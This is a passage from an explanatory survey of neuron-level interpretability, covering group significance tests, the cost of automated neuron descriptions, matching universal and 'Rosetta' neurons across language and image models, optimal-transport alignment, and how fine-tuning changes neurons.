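Researchers can conclude that neurons 1 and 2 together carry information that the rest of the layer lacks, but the data can't show which of them matters. A single neuron still has to pass the same threshold as under Bonferroni, so the method's advantage is in finding groups. The probability of any false result in the tree stays below 5% if the researchers build the tree from separate data and the individual p-values are valid.

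Each test checks whether a group helps predict the target once we know the activations of all the other units. We predict both the target and the group's activations from those other units, then check whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. In the football example, with concepts in place of neurons, match scores would fail this test because they don't improve the prediction once we know that the text is about football.

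The paper tests this on simulated DNA sequences with 32 short patterns and one unit to detect each pattern. The method's rate of false results stayed close to 5% in all the simulations. When irrelevant patterns tended to occur with relevant ones (a correlation of 0.5), testing each unit separately, without accounting for the others, produced at least one false result in almost every large dataset. When pairs of relevant patterns nearly always occurred together (a correlation of 0.9), the method narrowed the signal down to a pair or one of its members almost every time, even in the smallest datasets, which had 200 sequences. Testing one unit at a time while accounting for the others needed at least 2,000 sequences.

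The method selected 112 of 352 units in a real network that predicts which parts of zebrafish DNA are accessible in 12 cell types. Many of the selected units matched known patterns for the relevant cell types.

Nobody has yet applied the method to a language model or a long list of concepts. It tests what information a unit carries about the network's prediction target, but a concept label could replace the target. Our example would then require 320,000 whole-layer tests, one for each concept in each of the 32 layers. A layer of 14,336 neurons probably carries some information about almost any common concept, so most of these tests would pass and few branches would stop early. Predicting each group from thousands of other neurons also takes far more computation than updating running sums. The method seems more practical for a shortlist of concepts, or in a version that controls the false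 discovery rate, which the paper suggests as future work.

### The price of automatic descriptions

If a language model writes the descriptions, no list of concepts is needed, and the cost grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of neuron-concept pairs. Published prices vary widely because they cover different amounts of work. Using prices from July 30, 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

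Several of these prices are for SAE features, but describing a neuron from the same amount of text should cost about the same. The last column applies each price to the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Source and date | What the price covers | Per million units | For 458,752 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | One description, GPT-4o mini | $160 | $73 |
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | One description, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 | $1,560 |
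| EleutherAI, July 2024 | Detection or fuzzing on five examples, GPT-4o mini | $125 | $57 |
| EleutherAI, July 2024 | Simulation on five examples, GPT-4o mini | $4,700 | $2,156 |
| Choi and colleagues, October 2024 | 50 candidate descriptions per neuron, with scoring | $46,000 | $21,125 |
| *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2025 version | One description, Llama 3.1 70B | $200 | $92 |

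The figure from Choi and colleagues is what they actually paid: $15,951 to write the descriptions and $5,174 for 2,891 hours of GPU time to score them. This comes to about 4.6 cents per neuron but less than a tenth of a cent per candidate, so the number of candidates explains most of the gap between their price and the cheapest ones. The total excludes the cost of running Llama on more than 10 billion tokens to find each neuron's top passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid that step with VocabProj, but still have to pay for a language model to turn the token lists into descriptions.

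Human work is far more expensive. The person who wrote descriptions for Choi and colleagues spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron, looking at only its positive or only its negative activations. At that pace, describing every neuron once would take about 27,500 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

Language models are also too expensive to use for a full concept profile. At EleutherAI's price for detection with GPT-4o mini, checking all 4.6 billion pairs on five examples each would cost about $573,000, and five examples are far too few to pass the thresholds above. A cheaper plan is to use running sums for the whole table and pay for descriptions and detailed tests only on a shortlist.

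## Comparing neurons between models

One way to shortlist neurons is to pick those that reappear in several independently trained models. These are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run, and a description of a neuron in one model may also fit its counterparts in the others. Finding them takes work because training starts from random weights, so neuron 500 in one model has no particular connection with neuron 500 in another.

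### What whole-layer measures miss

Many methods for comparing networks, such as the popular centred kernel alignment (CKA), give a single score for a pair of layers. To compute the simplest form of CKA, we run the same inputs through both networks and subtract each neuron's average activation from its activations. Within each network, we then take the dot product of the layer's activation vectors for every pair of inputs, which gives a table of similarities between inputs. The CKA score is the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables.

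Suppose layer A has one neuron for city names and one for dates, and layer B holds the same information rotated by 45 degrees:

| Input | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City name | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Date | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so CKA gives a perfect score of 1. But no neuron in B does what a neuron in A does. B1 is positive for city names, negative for dates and zero when both appear, while B2 responds to either. Each neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each neuron in B.

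Shah and Khosla (2025) note in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* that several other common measures also ignore rotations. They do so by design, because researchers often care about the geometry of a whole layer rather than what single neurons respond to. But MLP activations have a privileged basis, so comparing neurons requires a method sensitive to rotation.

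### Universal neurons in GPT-2

The simplest such method is to record two neurons' activations on the same text and correlate them. Li, Yosinski and colleagues studied in 2015 whether separately trained networks learn the same things, and concluded that they share low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual axes. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for exceptions in five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Their procedure has four steps:

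1. Record every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens.
2. For each neuron in one model, find its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, and average the four results.
3. Repeat this after mixing each layer of the other models with a random matrix, which roughly rotates it. The result is a baseline for how well a neuron matches arbitrary directions.
4. Subtract the baseline, and call the neuron universal if the difference is above 0.5.

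Because the correlations are averaged, a universal neuron need not have a match in every training run. A neuron with correlations of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.25 has an average of 0.7, and with a baseline of 0.15 it would pass despite its low correlation with the fourth model. Such cases seem uncommon, since the highest and lowest of the four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average for universal neurons in GPT-2 medium.

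In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may be rarer in larger models, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is about as large as GPT-2 small. They compared models with identical designs and training data to give neurons the best chance of matching, so they expected fewer matches between models that differ more.

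Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as we would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families:

- Some respond to a particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. This group includes neurons for single letters, covering 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet.
- Some respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma.
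- Some respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is.
- Others respond to grammar, such as plurals or negation, or to a subject, such as places in Canada.

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in their own model, including 105 that respond to the token marking the start of a text. Few of these neurons have nearly identical weights, so they may agree on common inputs and differ on rarer ones, or compute the same thing with independent errors that partly cancel out.

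The five models also share patterns that can be seen without matching particular neurons between them. In all five, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens become more common from about the middle layer onwards. Near the last layer, the balance shifts suddenly towards neurons that suppress such a set.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of universal neurons for three thresholds:

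| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most of these universal neurons appeared in the first 100,000 steps. Over 80% of those that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% were in the last two layers. The share of neurons counted as universal depends much more on the choice of threshold than on further training, so the figure of about 5% partly reflects the threshold used.

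Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all universal neurons to zero greatly changed the models' predictions, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. The second claim needs checking, because the other neurons make up about 94% of the total, so removing them would delete most of the MLP layers.

### Matching models with different tokenizers

Models from different families divide text into different tokens, so their activations don't line up. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, solve this by keeping only the boundaries between tokens that both models share. Take the text "the meeting moved":

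| | Division of the text |
|---|---|
| Model A | the / meet / ing / moved |
| Model B | the / meeting / mov / ed |
| Shared boundaries | the / meeting / moved |

If a neuron in model A has an activation of 2 on "meet" and 4 on "ing", its value for "meeting" is their average, 3. Image models divide a picture into grids of different sizes, so the team resamples the activation maps to a common grid.

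They then correlate every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other and keep only mutual nearest neighbours. A pair qualifies if each neuron is the other's best match. Here are the correlations between three neurons in each of two imaginary models:

| | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| U2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| U3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

U1 and V1 are a mutual pair. U2 is also most similar to V1, but V1 is more similar to U1, so U2 has no partner even though its correlation with V1 is 0.70. U3 and V3 form a pair even though their correlation is only 0.12, because the rule requires no minimum correlation.

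Dravid and colleagues call the neurons in these pairs Rosetta Neurons. The criterion for them differs so much from the threshold for universal neurons that counts of the two are not comparable.

### The share of Rosetta Neurons falls with size

The team compared language models of roughly equal size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families, using about 10 million tokens for each pair. The models had between 100 million and 30 billion parameters, or about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta Neurons followed a power law:

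number of Rosetta Neurons = c × N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant that depends on the families, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7.

An exponent below 1 means the number of Rosetta Neurons grows more slowly than the total number of neurons. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons (10^0.6), so their share falls to about 40% of its former value. From 40,000 neurons to 2 million, their number would grow about tenfold and their share would fall to about a fifth of its original value.

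Matching image-recognition models with image generators gave exponents in the same range. The trend also held for neurons with partners in two other families at once. The power laws fit very well (R² around 0.99), but each curve has only three to six model sizes. With so few points, almost any steady growth looks fairly straight on a logarithmic plot, so the evidence is stronger for slower-than-proportional growth than for the exact formula.

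Matching procedures can produce patterns of their own, and this one is potentially very lenient. If all the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would have a mutual nearest neighbour by luck. Dravid and colleagues ran two controls:

- They matched untrained networks with random weights. This gave few pairs, and the number did not rise systematically with size.
- They shuffled the text positions for one of two trained models, so that each neuron kept the same set of activations but on the wrong tokens. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, again with no systematic trend.

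Real correlations evidently behave very differently from independent random numbers. One possible reason is that a few neurons with rare but very strong activations have the highest correlations by chance with almost every neuron they are compared with, and each of them can belong to only one pair. Whatever the reason, the controls are good evidence that the growth comes from neurons responding similarly to the same text.

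The image model DINOv2 showed a clear trend, but its successor, DINOv3, did not. DINOv3's training adds constraints on its internal activations, and the team suspects these reorganise the features. The method also needs a lot of compute, since matching two models of about 30 billion parameters took 24 hours on eight GPUs.

### A model of features competing for neurons

To explain the exponent, Dravid and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which a network has more features than neurons. They rank the features by importance, meaning how much each one helps the network's predictions, and assume that importance falls with rank r in proportion to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score, s_r. It is the share of variance that the feature contributes to its best neuron, divided by the share that comes from everything else. In a network with N neurons, training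 then solves this problem:

maximise Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature a little better is worth a lot if it is badly mixed with others and not much if it is already clean. The solution is

s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

up to a cut-off rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The cut-off grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

For example, let β be 2, and suppose that a feature needs an isolation of at least 3 to produce a match. The table compares two networks, one with a hundred times as many neurons as the other:

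| Rank of the feature | Isolation if κN = 100 | Isolation if κN = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 407 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 101 |
| 50 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

The top five features pass in the small network, and the top 50 pass in the large one. The large network has a hundred times as many neurons and ten times as many matches, so the number of matches grows as the number of neurons to the power 1/β = 0.5. The features that already passed in the small network also become much cleaner in the large one.

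Isolation affects how closely neurons match between models, because two neurons with the same main feature mix in different other features. If both have an isolation of s, their expected correlation is s / (1 + s), which is 0.75 for an isolation of 3 and 0.17 for an isolation of 0.2.

The model shows that a simple trade-off could produce the observed pattern, but it is weak evidence that the trade-off is the real cause. The paper does not measure β independently, so β can be chosen to fit any exponent below 1. The matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents in simulations, but the simulated neurons had isolation scores taken from the model, so the simulations test the procedure and not the assumptions about real networks.

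### Selectivity and a test on JavaScript

The model's more easily tested prediction is that Rosetta Neurons should become more selective in larger networks while other neurons remain mixed. For language models, the team measured the kurtosis of each neuron's vocabulary projection. High kurtosis is a rough sign that a neuron represents a single concept. Average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and stayed near zero for the others. This is useful evidence because the team matched neurons using only their activations, whereas kurtosis is calculated from their output weights.

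For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron had one visual feature in common. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and fell for other neurons. To check GPT-5.4's judgement, the team had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though its judgements about common features were based only on each neuron's top images.

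Rosetta Neurons in larger models also respond more to specialised text. In both Pythia and Qwen-2.5, code and mathematics made up a growing share of the passages that activated these neurons most as model size increased. Randomly chosen other neurons did not show this shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mix of data, so the shift in Pythia was not caused by larger models seeing a higher proportion of code.

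A practical test used one Rosetta Neuron from Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. The team ran the model on a collection of functions in six programming languages, of which JavaScript made up about 6% by tokens. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the top ones until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript portion. They then trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters further on this selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript (lower is better):

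| Training data | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by another neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript functions | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The other neuron came from the same layer and its description also mentioned JavaScript, but it responded to web programming more broadly, including PHP. The team chose both neurons beforehand using different text, so this is a strong test of their descriptions. However, it involves only one neuron of each kind, and the Rosetta Neuron was the most active of those with a JavaScript label, so the test doesn't show how selective Rosetta Neurons usually are.

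### Whether matched neurons have the same function

A mutual nearest neighbour is only the best match available, and even a high correlation can hide a difference. Suppose neuron X in one model responds to French and to chess, while neuron Y in another responds to French and to recipes. We also compute their attribution scores on a French prompt, where the gradient is 0.5 for both:

| | French | Chess | Recipes | Everything else | Attribution score |
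|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 9,890 | |
| Activation of X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Activation of Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

X and Y have equal attribution scores, and their correlation is 0.90 because French accounts for most of their activity. Only the concept profiles show that the neurons differ. Applying X's description to Y would lead to the wrong prediction that Y responds to chess. A good check is to collect passages that activate only one of the neurons, which here would all be about chess or recipes. Comparing profiles between models also requires putting activations on a common scale, for example by dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation.

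Correlated neurons can also have different effects. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, are most active when the next token does belong to that set. Neurons that promote years may be active in the same places, so matching by activation could pair a neuron that promotes years in one model with one that suppresses them in another. We would have to compare their output weights to notice.

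The opposite mistake is possible in gated models such as Qwen-2.5. Two neurons that differ only in the signs of w_in and w_out do exactly the same thing but have a correlation of −1, so a search for the highest correlation would miss them. Searching for strong correlations of either sign, and then checking the output weights, would avoid this.

### Comparing neurons by meaning

Correlating neurons' activations between two models requires running both models on the same inputs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, SemanticLens, that instead compares what activates the neurons. For each neuron in an image model, it collects the most activating images (30 is enough for a stable result on ImageNet) and crops them to the relevant region. It then turns each crop into a vector with a model such as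 CLIP and averages the vectors. Neurons from different networks therefore have vectors in the same space, and cosine similarity measures how alike two neurons are.

To compare whole networks M and N, the method finds the most similar neuron in N for each neuron in M and averages these similarities. The score depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose M has neurons for dogs and cats, while N has neurons for dogs, cats and cars, and the car neuron's best match in M has a similarity of 0.4. The score from M to N is 1, but the score from N to M is (1 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.8, because N represents everything M does and also cars. Unlike a CKA score, the individual similarities also show which concept M lacks.

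The average is a poor summary of a polysemantic neuron. If CLIP's vector is (1, 0) for dogs and (0, 1) for cars, a neuron that responds equally to both has an average of (0.5, 0.5). That average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with a dog neuron's vector, but it might perfectly match the vector of a neuron for dogs inside cars. Clustering the images first and keeping one vector per cluster would reduce this problem, but choosing the number of clusters is difficult, as described earlier. The vectors also reflect only a neuron's strongest activations, and they miss distinctions that CLIP doesn't make.

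### Soft matching by optimal transport

One-to-one matching is awkward when layers have different numbers of neurons. Optimal transport instead allows partial matches. Each layer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its neurons, and the distance between two neurons is 1 minus their correlation. The method moves the weight from one layer to the other so that the average distance it moves is as small as possible.

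Here is a layer of two neurons matched to a layer of three:

| | To V1 | To V2 | To V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost from U1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Cost from U2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight from U1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Weight from U2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

V2 gets half of its weight from each neuron, so it may combine their functions. But the method has to move all the weight, so even a neuron with no real counterpart gets partners. We therefore need to check the cost of each match as well as its weight.

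Shah and Khosla apply the idea to both neurons and layers. They first match the neurons for every pair of layers, then match the layers according to how well their neurons matched, so one layer in a shallow network can correspond to several in a deeper one. They score a match by rebuilding each unit's activations in one model from those in the other and correlating the results with the real values on new text. For six pairs of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models, the average correlation was between 0.38 and 0.56. Layers at similar relative depths tended to match.

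The scores fell only slightly, to between 0.37 and 0.51, when the team assigned the layers at random but still matched the neurons within them, so a good score is weak evidence that the layers correspond. The team also averaged activations over all the tokens in a prompt, which would hide a neuron that responds to one word.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Neurons don't need to be matched when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because each neuron keeps its position. Comparing each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with its counterpart in a fine-tuned version takes 458,752 correlations, whereas comparing all pairs would take about 210 billion. But fine-tuning may change a neuron's function, and studies that measure this give very different impressions.

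*Flash Interpretability* (2025) projects each neuron's input vector onto the vocabulary and finds the top token. This token was the same in the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B for 75.4% of neurons. It changed for the other 24.6%, or about 113,000 neurons, though some of these changes may be trivial, such as from "dog" to "dogs". One neuron had "dog" as its top token in both versions. When the researchers fixed its activation at a very high value in the Instruct version, the model always named dogs as its favourite animal.

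By contrast, *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) picked the 200 neurons most relevant to a task in the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models, and found that the lists for the two versions of a model shared only 8–29% of their neurons. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning largely replaces the neurons involved seems too strong. Two random lists of 200 would share less than one neuron on average, so even 8% is far above chance. A list of top neurons also exaggerates small changes, since a neuron that falls from 190th to 210th counts as lost. To interpret the overlap, we would need to know how much two lists from the same model differ when they come from different prompts.

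Measures based on weights have the opposite weakness, because they can make a real change look negligible. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with false answers, defines a neuron's drift as

drift = 1 − cos(w before, w after)

and computes it separately for the input and output vectors. Suppose the cosine is 0.99, so the drift is only 0.01. The new vector is then 0.99 times the old one plus 0.14 times some direction at right angles to it. If the residual stream has a component of 1 along the old vector and −10 along the new direction, the dot product changes from 1 to −0.4. The definition also leaves out the gate vector, which mostly determines whether a gated neuron is active. And a neuron whose own weights are unchanged may still behave differently if earlier layers now write something else to the stream.

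Studies disagree about how much fine-tuning changes neurons, perhaps partly because they measure activations on different text. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that training on a specialised domain changed neurons' activation patterns only slightly. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) looked only at neurons that respond to particular instructions and found marked changes. In LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuning added such neurons mainly in the early and late layers. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared whole layers of Gemma-2-9B before and after instruction tuning. The layers' activations were similar on ordinary web text, but the later layers differed on instructions.

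After fine-tuning, a neuron's description may still hold on web text but fail on the chat prompts that the fine-tuned model was trained to answer. A direct test would run the original and fine-tuned models on both kinds of text and compare each neuron's concept profiles. It would also compare profiles from two separate samples of text in the same model, because only differences larger than the variation between samples are evidence that fine-tuning changed the neuron.
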